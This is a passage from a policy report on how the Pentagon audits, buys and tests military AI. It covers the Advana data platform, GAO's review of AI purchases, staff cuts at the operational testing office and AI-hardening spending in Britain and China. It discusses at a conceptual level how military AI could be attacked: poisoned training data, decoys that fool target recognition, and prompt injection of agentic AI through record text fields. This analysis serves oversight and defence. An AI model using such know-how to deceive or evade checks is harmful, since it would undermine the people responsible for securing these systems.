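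This last step is the least certain, because the auditors do not say which AI models use Advana's data. Nothing in their findings suggests that target-recognition software trains on it, so the danger is greater for planning and supply than for drones.

That could change as the Pentagon rebuilds Advana. The Department of War's January memo, *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026), splits the work among three teams. The new design centres on a War Data Platform, which the Pentagon will expand for warfighting and intelligence missions. One team will also help other parts of the department connect "agentic" AI, software that carries out tasks with little supervision. An AI agent that reads records from hundreds of systems is exposed to false numbers and to prompt injection through the records' text fields.

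The new platform may have better controls than the old one. The Department of War has announced a clean opinion from independent examiners for November 2025 to June 2026. But they examined controls over financial reporting, so their opinion does not settle whether the non-financial connections that failed the inspector general's audit are now safer.

There is no public evidence that anyone has poisoned Advana's data. The auditors reported no cases, but they would probably have missed one because they tested the controls and did not check whether the records in the source systems were accurate.

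### Buying AI without knowing how to test it

GAO's review covers the purchasing that the inspector general left out in 2024. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines 13 purchases at four departments and agencies. Four belong to the Pentagon:

- Maven, the targeting system
- Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to build shared AI infrastructure and provide testing services
- Cyclops, which helps the Army's planned XM-30 combat vehicle find targets
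- NIPRGPT, an Air Force chatbot

GAO chose these cases for their variety, so they are not a representative sample. The Pentagon now has a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities, which it did not have in 2020.

Officials told GAO that the Pentagon originally funded Maven without well-defined requirements, to get the technology as quickly as possible. They later found that they could not hold companies to their weekly deliveries, because the contracts did not specify what the companies had to achieve. They are now adding performance requirements to follow-on contracts. The same problem would arise with hardening models against attack, because a company has no duty to fix a model that a red team can fool unless its contract sets a standard for resisting attack.

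Every agency that GAO consulted found testing difficult. NIST officials said no well-defined, universal test for AI exists because the systems are so varied and complex. Maven's managers dealt with this by giving several companies small contracts and trying their products before making larger purchases.

In guidance that GAO used as a yardstick, the White House budget office advises agencies to test AI before buying it, with data that the seller cannot see and that closely resembles what the system will meet in use. Hiding the data stops a company from tuning its product to the test. But data from normal use contains few or no deliberate attacks, so a model could score very well and still be easy to deceive. GAO did not assess whether any of the four Pentagon programmes had tested for this weakness.

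Data rights were another common problem. Maven's managers held a two-day meeting with lawyers and contracting staff to work out which rights to data and intellectual property the government needed, and still wanted more training afterwards. GAO mainly discusses how these rights affect competition, cost and sharing results.

Rights to a model and its training data probably matter for hardening too, although GAO does not draw the connection. A government that cannot inspect the training data cannot search it for poisoned examples. If it also lacks the right to retrain the model or hand it to another firm, it has to wait for the original supplier to fix any weakness.

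That dependence on the supplier may be expensive. One proposal for the XM-30's targeting AI included licence fees of about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the whole fleet, on top of the price of the vehicles. The Army rejected it and is looking for cheaper terms. Target-recognition software needs frequent updates, and the licence terms could determine how often the Army can afford to update it.

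GAO recommended that the Pentagon collect the lessons of its AI purchases, including contract clauses that worked well, and put them in a repository for all federal agencies, and the Pentagon agreed. If anyone writes good clauses on security testing, the repository could spread them. It is less suitable for lessons about actual weaknesses, which the Pentagon would probably want to keep secret.

### Too few specialists

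Staff shortages come up in all four reviews. In 2020 the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was trying to replace temporary staff, who were on loan for up to six months, with permanent employees. In 2024 officials blamed the late directive partly on a lack of people to publish policy. In 2026 the AI office gave high turnover and unfilled jobs as reasons for Advana's missing agreements and poor access records. Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed, including the Pentagon, had too little access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers.

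These experts define what a system must do, judge companies' bids and check the results. Maven's managers reported building teams that combined computer scientists, software engineers, testers and cybersecurity specialists. An AI red team needs a similar mix of skills. If the Pentagon struggles to find enough specialists to buy AI, it will probably find it even harder to staff red teams that attack AI, which are the third mark of maturity.

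A staff shortage is also a convenient explanation, because it blames a lack of resources, but it does not explain everything at Advana. Officials there also told the auditors that they had not believed the NIST rules applied to such a large and complicated system, a mistake that more staff would not have corrected.

### The Maven evaluation that nobody can read

In February 2026 the inspector general's office completed a joint evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had integrated Maven. This is the review most likely to cover AI in combat, but DoD OIG lists it as classified, with no redacted version. The public therefore has no independent assessment of Maven, the Pentagon's most heavily used targeting software, beyond what GAO found about its contracts.

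On 29 June 2026, DoW OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) announced a check on open recommendations about AI policy and procedures. The check covers five earlier reports, including the Maven evaluation, which implies that the Maven evaluators had recommended changes and that some remained unfinished more than four months later. Those changes may be unrelated to security.

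Another of the five reports, on language technology in the intelligence agencies, is also classified, and two are about quantum technology. Only the 2024 evaluation of the AI office is both public and mainly about AI. The check does not cover the Advana audit or the 2020 audit, whose recommendations on passwords and servers are still open. The June memo gives no completion date.

### Has any audit examined counter-AI?

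None of the four public reviews examines counter-AI directly. The Army director's comments in 2020 came closest, but they were a response to the auditors' work, not a finding. The auditors also did not look at tools for defeating an opponent's AI.

This does not show that the Pentagon's AI is untested or easy to fool. A programme may have run its own test attacks and kept the results secret, and the classified Maven evaluation may discuss them. Auditors also work on the questions they are given. Two senators requested GAO's review, and one of them chairs a subcommittee on intellectual property, which may explain why data rights received more attention than decoys.

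Another likely reason is that auditors need a standard to measure against. The inspector general could fail Advana on five controls because NIST had written them down and Pentagon policy made them binding. Even so, the Pentagon had let Advana keep using the 2013 edition of NIST's controls, which lacks eight newer ones that affect connections between systems. To fail a drone for being too easy to deceive, an auditor would need a similar rule about how much deception it must withstand. The security standards for military AI that Congress ordered in the 2026 defence authorisation act could provide one if they cover deception as well as theft and sabotage.

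The absence does mean that outsiders have no independent finding on how well any of these systems resists attack, and that none of the recommendations in the four reviews requires an official to address this. When auditors criticise passwords, the official responsible has to reply in writing, and the recommendation stays open until someone proves the problem is fixed. No Pentagon official is under that pressure to fix a targeting model that mistakes a decoy for a tank, unless it comes from a classified report.

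## Can the Pentagon's testing offices check AI before it is fielded?

Two Pentagon offices oversee the testing of new weapons, and either could include deliberate attacks on AI systems in the testing it oversees. One has published a guidebook on testing AI, but programmes don't have to follow it. The other, the operational testing office, is more independent, but it has about a third of the civilian posts it had in May 2025. It has also lost the directorate that helped sponsor its research on testing AI.

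### Where an attack would fit

A new weapon normally goes through developmental testing first, in which contractors and government engineers look for design faults. It then undergoes operational testing under realistic conditions before full-rate production or deployment. Live-fire testing examines how well the weapon survives enemy fire and how much damage it does. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), the Pentagon's research and engineering chief oversees developmental testing, while the operational testing office oversees operational and live-fire testing. The armed services' own test organisations carry out the tests. For the largest programmes, the operational testing office must by law approve every operational test plan.

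Suppose the new system is software that finds vehicles in drone video. During developmental testing, engineers could corrupt part of its training data, or doctor thousands of images, and measure how far its accuracy falls. These tests are cheap, and the design is still easy to change at that stage. During operational testing, soldiers could fly the drone over a range where another unit had set out decoys and painted lorries, while a red team tried to break into the network. That would show whether the operators noticed anything wrong. The Pentagon would need both kinds of test, because an attack that works on a computer may fail outdoors, as RAND found when it printed patterns for its Jeep.

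The operational testing office already judges whether weapons can survive cyber attacks, and testing them against attacks on AI would fit naturally into that work. The office still needs an agreed method for carrying out these attacks, and SABER is trying to provide one.

AI also makes any single test less useful. The Pentagon has traditionally done its main operational test on the first small production batch. That works for a lorry, but a recognition model that developers retrain every few weeks may behave differently by the time it reaches units. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that testing once and deploying forever is obsolete for generative models because they change constantly. The same is true of target recognition software in a war like Ukraine's, where it needs continual updates.

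### Guidance that nobody has to follow

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) explains to government test teams why they can no longer test many AI components exhaustively. The models' outputs are hard to predict and can change when the input changes slightly. Many models are also opaque, have huge numbers of internal settings, and depend on their training data in complicated ways.

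An attacker can exploit several of these properties. Evasion attacks often rely on small changes to the input, and poisoning works through the training data. But the executive summary does not mention an enemy doing either, and none of the guidebook's section headings concerns deliberate attack. The guidebook is more than 130 pages long and could cover attacks under model assessment or certification, but the headings suggest that the Pentagon didn't organise its advice around an opponent.

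Some of the general advice would also help against attackers, such as involving testers early and making sure that the requirements can be tested. For example, testers can't pass or fail a drone on a requirement that it "resist deception", but they could check whether it still finds 80 per cent of vehicles when half of them carry radar reflectors.

The guidebook also recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof to supplement physical tests. In principle, a proof could show that no change below a certain size will make a model relabel a particular image. Such a proof would not cover an inflatable tank, which is a different object rather than a small change to the image of a real tank.

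Generative AI will have to wait for later editions, so the guidebook, like SABER, offers little help with language models.

The guidebook is not binding, so a programme manager can skip its advice without breaking a rule. GAO's review of the Pentagon's testing rules covered policies but not guidance, because guidance is generally optional. The developmental testing office also admits on its page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that the methods and tools for assessing AI are "still emerging".

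The operational testing office has worked on a stronger document, a Pentagon manual on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In its fiscal 2024 *Executive Summary*, the office listed the manual among its new policies and said it expected to publish it by early fiscal 2025. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported in January 2025 that several new testing manuals had come out, probably including this one.

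A manual has more authority than a guidebook, but officials can now set such rules aside. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements not set by law, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The strategy also requires the Pentagon to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release. SABER allows nine months to attack a single type of ground vehicle. That research programme is still developing its methods, so a routine test should be quicker, but 30 days would still leave little time to find and fix weaknesses.

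Kane and Chaudhry found a similar problem in a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026. The memorandum made assurance, which includes checking that AI is reliable and robust, one of four priorities, but assigned no office or money to it. That leaves assurance without the first two marks of maturity, a funded budget line and a responsible owner.

### What the operational testers say about themselves

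Before the cuts, testing AI was an official goal of the operational testing office (DOT&E). Its strategy aimed for "adequate assessment" of how well AI-enabled systems perform in operation and whether they meet ethical standards. DOT&E's *FY 2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes a shared software platform for trying out AI test methods and a workshop on whether troops trust AI. Research to define the criteria and measurements was still under way.

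The office started with limited capacity to test AI. In 2023 the National Academies committee found that the Air Force largely tested AI with ad hoc procedures. According to Bertuca's summary, the 2024 annual report also acknowledged that testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against emerging technologies such as AI.

A year later the staffing problem remained. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the fiscal 2025 report, calls for more expertise in software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. The office also wants more people for cyber red teams and more knowledge of how attackers and defenders use AI in cyberspace. That knowledge is different from knowing how to fool a targeting model, though one team could learn both.

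Two of the office's other requests would help with counter-AI, though it made them for broader reasons. It wants test ranges to have realistic mock-ups of enemy vehicles, with the camouflage and decoys an enemy would typically use. A drone with target-recognition software could then face the kind of deception used in the Chinese exercise at Zhurihe. In its introduction to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office also asks for equipment that can imitate AI-enabled enemy systems. That equipment could serve as a target in tests of American tools meant to defeat an opponent's AI.

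Neither the office's 2024 strategy chapter nor the introduction, executive summary and resources chapter of its 2025 report describes an adversarial test of a named AI system. The 2025 contents page lists more than 80 programmes, from the F-35 fighter to a chemical detector, but Maven is not among them and no title includes "artificial intelligence". Some of the listed weapons, such as uncrewed aircraft, may include AI, and testers may have attacked it as part of a cyber test.

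In fiscal 2025 the office also completed a report on "Testing for Artificial Intelligence System Survivability", which the Senate Armed Services Committee had requested. The office counts withstanding cyber and electronic attack as part of survivability, so the senators were asking roughly the right question about counter-AI. The office's annual report gives only that report's title and status.

Of the 12 systems whose survivability the office judged in fiscal 2025, it found four not survivable and two only partly survivable, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. Their developers had presumably tried to secure them, so AI that no independent team has attacked in testing could easily do as badly.

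The office also found testing wholly or partly inadequate in 10 of 26 evaluations, a share similar to earlier years. Its reasons included early fielding without any operational testing. It also noted that cyber testers had not been allowed to test some networks. An AI red team would face the same obstacles.

### How deep were the cuts?

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate redundant work and anything the law did not require. His memo cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. The number later rose to 45, 64 per cent below the original. Only 106 of the original 126 posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), so the office lost somewhat fewer people than posts. None of these figures includes military staff.

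Congress asked GAO to review the effects. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, breaks down the authorised posts as follows:

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
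| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Sum of the rows** | **89** | **30** | **45** |
| **Authorised total** | **126** | **30** | **45** |

The rows for May 2025 add up to 37 fewer posts than the total. Two directorates that the office closed probably account for most or all of the difference, because neither has a row and the later columns add up correctly. Military Times reported that one covered networked, space and missile defence systems, and the other covered strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies.

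The table does not reliably show how many posts each directorate had. It lists 14 posts for space and strategic warfare in May 2025, but the office created that unit only during the reorganisation. GAO may have moved some posts from the old space directorate into the new row. If so, more of the missing 37 belonged to emerging technologies.

The emerging technologies directorate mattered for AI. Along with the office's chief scientist and its adviser on software and AI, the directorate's acting head sponsored the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), a research project led from Virginia Tech. Some of this work may have moved elsewhere in the office, but no remaining unit has emerging technologies in its name.

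Cyber testing recovered most of its posts, which fell from 10 to 5 and then rose to 9, while land warfare kept only 5 of its 19. This preserves some of the most useful skills for hardening AI, since the National Academies committee considered cyber access the most likely way for attackers to reach an AI system. It helps less against attacks through a camera or radar, such as decoys. Testing against those requires people who understand sensors, and the remaining staff told GAO that the office now has gaps in electronic warfare expertise.

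Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support, which cut off access to a central store of test data for about two months. Staff had less secure workspace for classified programmes. The deputy directors had held a civilian rank roughly equal to a two-star general's, which helped them deal with the services. Military Times reported that the office replaced them with lower-ranking staff who do the job alongside their own, although its director was trying to create more senior posts. Lower-ranking staff may find it harder to tell a service that its new drone is too easy to fool.

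The Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI is also short-staffed, with only three of its ten posts filled by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

### Fewer programmes under independent oversight

The operational testing office had 265 programmes on its oversight list in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025, a fall of 35 per cent. The number had been between 237 and 266 for the previous four years.

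Other published counts are lower. POGO, a watchdog group, put the cut at 99 programmes in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* reports that the list of 31 July 2025 had 152 entries. The office's own figure of 173 is for 30 September, so the office may have added programmes after July or counted them differently.

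The fall exaggerates the loss of oversight. GAO found that some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended. Others left because the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary. The services still run their own trials of weapons that leave the list.

Even so, the list shrank less than the staff did. In 2024 the office had about two programmes for every authorised civilian post. With 173 programmes, it had almost six per post when staffing was lowest and has nearly four now. This ratio is a rough measure of workload, because some posts are administrative and programmes vary enormously in size. But staff also told GAO that they had more programmes than before, some in fields they did not know well.

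Coverage is thinnest in the middle tier of acquisition, the route for rapid prototyping and fielding. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Some of the other 95 or so probably involve AI, since the route suits technology that changes quickly. The route is also becoming more important. GAO's 2026 review of weapon programmes found that the cost of the middle-tier portfolio had risen as more of the largest programmes used the route.

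Staff at the testing office worry that the services could use the middle tier to avoid operational and live-fire tests. The law does not explicitly require the office to oversee these programmes, and GAO suggested that Congress consider whether it should.

AI software could also escape attention because it may cost too little. A programme can go on the oversight list if it costs enough to count as major, and a bomber is more likely to meet that threshold than a recognition model. The office can also add a programme because Congress is interested in it or because it provides a critical capability, but with fewer staff it has less room to do so.

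### The Pentagon's case for a smaller office

Hegseth argued in his memo that much of the office's work was redundant and slowed weapons delivery, and he projected savings of $300 million a year. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the change would return the office to the role Congress had given it and show more trust in the services, DefenseScoop reported. Hegseth later made it general policy to accept more risk in acquisition.

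The argument about trust has some merit. AI needs frequent testing by people who know the system, and a small central office can't repeat every test after every update. A service's own testers, working beside the developers, could attack each new version of a model within days. GAO also acknowledges that the reorganisation streamlined some processes.

The office also kept working. It approved 87 test plans and published 43 reports in fiscal 2025, although that year began in October 2024, almost eight months before the cuts.

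The case is weaker on independence. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Responsible Statecraft that the services' testers answer to the same leaders who want the weapon fielded (*Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*). That conflict of interest matters more for adversarial tests than for ordinary ones, because a drone's failure to fly is obvious, while its vulnerability to decoys stays hidden until someone uses one.

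The Pentagon has also not shown how it decided that the work was redundant. In a letter of 12 August 2026, two Democratic members of Congress asked for the analysis behind the cuts and the projected savings (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Congress had already directed the testing office, in a statement accompanying the 2026 appropriations act, to report on the cuts' effects within 60 days of enactment. The office had not reported by May 2026, and in June it was analysing its workforce and workload.

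GAO concluded that the cuts limit how widely and thoroughly the office can oversee testing. The office's own staff went further, warning that troops could receive weapons with undocumented faults. The staff know the work but also have reason to defend it. Military Times notes that the review identified a risk but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. Such a case would be hard to find so soon, because an undocumented fault would probably first show up in use.

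### Would better test policies solve the problem?

Restoring the staff would not be enough, because GAO also found problems in the test policies. A December 2025 report compared the policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital models of the product, and collecting users' opinions throughout. The policies for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most weapons spending, largely left these practices out. The policies for software and urgent purchases covered them somewhat better.

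GAO made 13 recommendations to the Pentagon and the services. Officials agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026 they had not acted on any of them, according to the letter from Congress.

The recommendations are about delivering weapons faster, but they would also make adversarial testing easier. A red team that joined a project early could find weaknesses while they were still cheap to fix. Repeated test cycles would let it attack each new version of a model. It could also try thousands of attacks on a digital twin, a detailed virtual copy of a system, before taking the best few to a test range. The range would still be necessary because a virtual camera may not reproduce the glare, dust and distance that weaken many attacks.

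In November 2025, after GAO had sent the Pentagon its draft, Hegseth ordered a wider overhaul of acquisition. His memo called for modern test facilities and more adaptable testing, which fits GAO's advice, but also for less oversight of testing. A programme could therefore test more often without testers from outside its own service ever attacking its system.

### The reports disappear from public view

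On 30 July 2026 the operational testing office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. Amy Henninger, the office's director, ordered the removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which cites Bloomberg. Readers now officially need a Common Access Card to see the reports. The card is issued to military personnel and certain government employees and contractors.

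The Pentagon justified the removal by arguing that adversaries could use AI and other tools to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American defences. By this reasoning, the removal is a form of counter-AI, much like the change to secrecy rules that the Army's AI director proposed in 2020.

The concern is reasonable, because a language model can search thousands of pages for recurring faults much faster than an analyst can. But removing old reports does little to address it, because anyone could have copied them during the previous 25 years. POGO also found on 17 August that many of the files were still on the Pentagon's site for anyone who knew the addresses, and it has since put copies in a public archive. Withholding future reports would be more effective, because nobody has copied those yet.

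POGO argues that the removal appears to break the law. One statute requires the office to give Congress an unclassified annual report with no restrictions on sharing. Another requires the Pentagon to post reports to Congress on a public website. Critics quoted in Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) see the removal as part of a wider effort to reduce oversight.

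The Pentagon took the same reports off its website once before, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Tom Christie, who then ran the testing office, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking was "why advertise that our weapons don't work". He favoured putting the reports back so that the public could hold weapons programmes to account.

A Pentagon official did not tell Responsible Statecraft whether future annual reports would be public. The next report will cover fiscal 2026, the first full year after the cuts, and should appear in early 2027 if it follows the usual schedule. If the Pentagon restricts it, outsiders will lose their best chance to learn how the smaller office has coped and whether it has begun to attack AI systems in its tests.

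## Do other countries show the same imbalance?

Britain and China are the only other countries with usable public figures, and in both the visible effort to field AI far exceeds the visible effort to harden it. The imbalance is therefore probably not unique to the United States. The foreign evidence is much thinner than the American evidence, and very little of it covers defeating an opponent's AI. No comparable figures seem to exist for NATO, the European Union, Russia or Ukraine.

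### Britain: one small laboratory

The UK government's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) gives detailed spending for four financial years, 2026/27 to 2029/30, and only broad totals for 2030 to 2035. Its chapter on AI names four projects worth £300 million in total:

- £100 million for Taskforce RAID, a new team that is to get AI to the forces quickly
- £100 million for Project FRONTIER, which supplies software to support decisions, and related work
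- £80 million for AI that helps army commanders decide
- £20 million for AI that sorts data from underwater surveillance

None of the four is for AI security. Much more AI money goes to other programmes, such as the Digital Targeting Web, which is meant to connect sensors, commanders and weapons.

The clearest public figure for hardening comes from outside the plan. In November 2024 the government announced a Laboratory for AI Security Research with £8.2 million from its Integrated Security Fund, according to the laboratory's website (LASR, 2024). Its partners include the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast.

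| Laboratory's £8.2 million compared with | Planned spending, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Four named AI projects | £300 million | 2.7% |
| Digital Targeting Web | £1.8 billion | 0.5% |
| "AI and autonomy" in the plan's table of novel technology | £3.6 billion | 0.2% |
| All autonomous systems | Over £5 billion | Under 0.2% |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. The plan also gives a lower figure of £740 million for the targeting web, apparently for a selection of its most important investments. A year earlier, in *UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber warfare capabilities*, the government had promised more than £1 billion. Comparing that amount with either of the newer figures wouldn't reliably show whether funding rose or fell.

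A bigger problem with the ratios is that the laboratory's money and the plan's money cover different periods. *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security* describes the £8.2 million as initial funding and says the government invited companies to contribute. If the government paid the same amount in each of the four years to 2029/30, the total would be £32.8 million, or 11 per cent of the spending on the four named projects and 0.9 per cent of the "AI and autonomy" spending.

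The true share of military hardening could also be smaller, for other reasons. The laboratory serves national security in general, and the minister who launched it talked about adversaries turning AI against Britain, so some of its research may deal with attackers who use AI rather than attacks on AI. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, is one of at least five government bodies involved, and there doesn't seem to be a public figure for its share or for its own work on adversarial attacks.

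Still, Britain has a publicly named AI security institution with its own funding, and the Pentagon's research list includes no equivalent. The £8.2 million was worth about $10 million at the time, not far below the $12.6 million in known awards under DARPA's SABER programme, and Britain's defence budget is much smaller. Britain does slightly better than the United States on the first mark of maturity, a funded line with a recognisable name, though the money comes from a security fund rather than the defence budget.

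In the UK, fielding AI has the stronger position in the military hierarchy. Taskforce RAID reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces, and has a ringfenced budget. It works in sprints of six to nine months on four problems: planning, swarms, intelligence analysis, and operating where an enemy disrupts signals. The last might include some hardening, but the UK government describes it as a way to understand the electromagnetic environment.

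The plan promises a policy on "Dependable AI" and assigns a new centre for uncrewed systems to set assurance models. Either could lead to tests against deliberate attack, but neither has a published budget for such tests.

As in the United States, spending on hardening could also fall under broader headings. The plan sets aside £1.4 billion for cyber work, and 1 per cent of that would be £14 million, well above the laboratory's funding. The plan also omits some highly sensitive capabilities. The government says it will brief the National Audit Office on them, so auditors may eventually see British counter-AI work that is kept from the public.

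British counter-drone spending also resembles the American pattern. The plan provides over £750 million for countering drones, about 15 per cent of what it provides for autonomous systems. The equivalent American ratios were 16 and 23 per cent. In both countries, little of this money is clearly for counter-AI.

Parliament has so far focused on the plan as a whole. The House of Lords Library reports broad support for the plan's direction, but doubts among parliamentarians and defence experts about whether the funding is sufficient. If it is insufficient, AI security will have to compete for money with submarines and fighter aircraft, and it has no line of its own in the plan's AI chapter.

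### NATO and the European Union

No public figures appear to compare NATO's or the EU's spending on military AI with their spending on AI security research. Their members buy most military equipment through national budgets, so even good figures for the two organisations would leave out most European spending. A proper European comparison would have to examine each national budget, and the American and British cases suggest that some spending on hardening AI systems would be listed under other names in each.

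The £8.2 million for the AI security laboratory could also easily be counted twice, as British and as NATO spending. The money is British, but the British minister announced the laboratory at a NATO conference and urged the alliance to adapt to AI.

### China: what 343 contracts can show

China publishes no budget line for military AI, so researchers at CSET, the Georgetown University centre that counted American AI research, have used procurement notices. Their most useful study for this comparison is *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), because it sorts contracts by purpose.

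The researchers started with 66,207 notices that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies had published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. Of these, 18,354 were public announcements of equipment contracts. The researchers searched them for 14 terms, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", and found 523 possible AI contracts. After reading the names and descriptions, they removed 180, including one for semi-automated blasting equipment. That left 343, or 1.9 per cent of the public contracts.

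They sorted the 343 by hand:

| Use | Contracts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 121 | 35% |
| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 63 | 18% |
| Maintenance and logistics | 38 | 11% |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | 8% |
| Simulation and training | 22 | 6% |
| Command and control | 15 | 4% |
| Automated target recognition | 14 | 4% |
| Other | 41 | 12% |

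The sorting was partly a matter of judgement. When the researchers checked their labels against those of an AI research assistant, only half matched. The figure rose to 62 per cent after one researcher reviewed the differences and changed some labels. A difference of a few contracts between two categories therefore means little, but vehicles have a large enough lead to be reliably ranked first. The study's conclusion instead lists information operations and electronic warfare as the largest group of contracts, but the counts are a better guide.

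The study has no category for counter-AI. *China invests in artificial intelligence to counter US Joint Warfighting Concept* (Fedasiuk, 2021), by the study's lead author, comes closest to counting contracts for hardening AI. It reported that none of the roughly 350 contracts focused on building resilient networks or secure datasets. One contract paid for a platform to warn of cyber threats, but that platform uses AI to protect a network, not to protect the AI itself.

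Finding no hardening contracts in a sample of 343 Chinese AI contracts doesn't show that China does less hardening than the United States. If hardening made up 0.06 per cent of China's AI contracts, matching the lowest American spending ratio, a sample of that size would contain 0.2 hardening contracts on average, so finding none would be the normal result. At 2.7 per cent, the highest British ratio, it would contain about nine. The count of zero therefore makes a large open market in AI security unlikely in China.

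Secrecy and short descriptions make the count even less reliable. About a quarter of all notices were confidential or secret. The public ones contained few technical details, so a contract for target-recognition software could include resistance to decoys even if the notice didn't mention it.

The method is close to useless for finding tools that defeat an opponent's AI, because the researchers searched for equipment that contains AI. Dummy guns like those that fooled the targeting software at Zhurihe contain none, so a contract for 1,000 of them would not have been among the 343 unless its title included a word such as "intelligent".

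The electronic warfare contracts are the most likely place to find such tools. The examples that Fedasiuk and colleagues describe include a system for monitoring public opinion online and a $160,000 jamming drone, but none is clearly meant to attack AI. Outside the contracts, they found Chinese research on jamming two American drone-swarm projects, LOCUST and Gremlins. That is closer to defeating AI, but jamming the links between drones may leave the software on each drone working normally.

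### How much does China spend?

Fedasiuk and colleagues estimated that the Chinese military spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related equipment. They found that 1.9 per cent of public contracts were for AI and applied that percentage to an equipment budget of about $86 billion, which assumes that AI's share of the money equals its share of the contracts. Most of the estimate depends on that assumption, because the AI contracts with a published price averaged only $240,000 and totalled about $49 million.

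The researchers regard $1.6 billion as a minimum because the largest projects are probably secret. They estimate that Chinese spending roughly matched American spending in 2020. Other analysts had put the American figure at $0.8–1.3 billion for AI and another $1.7–3.5 billion for uncrewed and autonomous systems. Spending in both countries may have changed in the six years since. Without a figure for Chinese counter-AI spending to compare with the $1.6 billion, it is impossible to calculate a ratio for China.

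### Newer notices, but no newer count

CSET has since collected much larger samples, but it hasn't used them to count counter-AI. Its *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) covers 2,857 AI contract awards from 2023 and 2024, but sorts the winners by type of organisation rather than by what the military bought.

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years. They used keywords and a language model to find the AI-related documents, translated them with the model, and read a large subset themselves. They gave no totals by task because some requests were too vague to classify and others covered several tasks.

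A few of the requests they describe come close to counter-AI:

- Facial recognition cameras with "anti-spoofing features" are a real case of hardening, since spoofing means fooling the camera, for example with a photograph.
- One request sought target recognition that could pick out camouflaged people. This would make the AI harder to deceive, though ordinary camouflage is usually meant for human eyes.
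- Another asked for four models to detect deepfakes and three datasets to test them. These protect people from AI-made images and do nothing to protect an AI system.
- Algorithms to counteract jamming would protect radio links, and perhaps the drones that depend on them.

By 2024 at least one Chinese unit was asking for protection against a deliberate attack on AI, which the 2020 contracts had not visibly included. This is too little evidence to call a trend, especially since the camera request was for military base security, where spoofing is a familiar problem that commercial suppliers already handle.

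These documents are also requests, and Probasco and colleagues could not tell which ones led to working systems. Most had small budgets, and many allowed only three to six months for the work. The study largely leaves out robots and autonomous vehicles, which CSET plans to cover later, so it has the least information about the drones whose software an enemy would most want to fool.

An outsider could improve on the 2020 count by recoding all 343 contracts with categories for hardening and defeating, since CSET has published the raw data. The 2023–24 requests would be harder to study. They are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues withheld references to individual documents because of their sensitivity.

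### Russia and Ukraine

No published figure separates counter-AI from the rest of Russian or Ukrainian defence spending. Spending may also be a poor measure of counter-AI efforts there. If the stripes on Russian lorries are meant to confuse Ukrainian drones, they cost a few tins of paint per vehicle and probably never appear in a budget.

Speed of response would be a better measure, but the public record is too incomplete to calculate it. Photographs date the stripes to the summer of 2026 but do not show when Russian units first met the drones that prompted them, so the delay could be weeks or more than a year. Ukraine's continual updates to its recognition models count as both fielding and hardening, so any split of their cost between the two would be arbitrary.

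The UK government credits Ukraine with using rapid procurement to develop autonomous systems, electronic warfare, counter-drone equipment and AI. If that is accurate, Ukraine is advancing new drones and the means of stopping them together, and it may not have the wide gap between the two kinds of effort found in the United States. This is a guess based on one sentence in a British planning document, but it fits wartime conditions, in which a Ukrainian drone maker learns within days when its product stops working.

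### An American habit or a general one?

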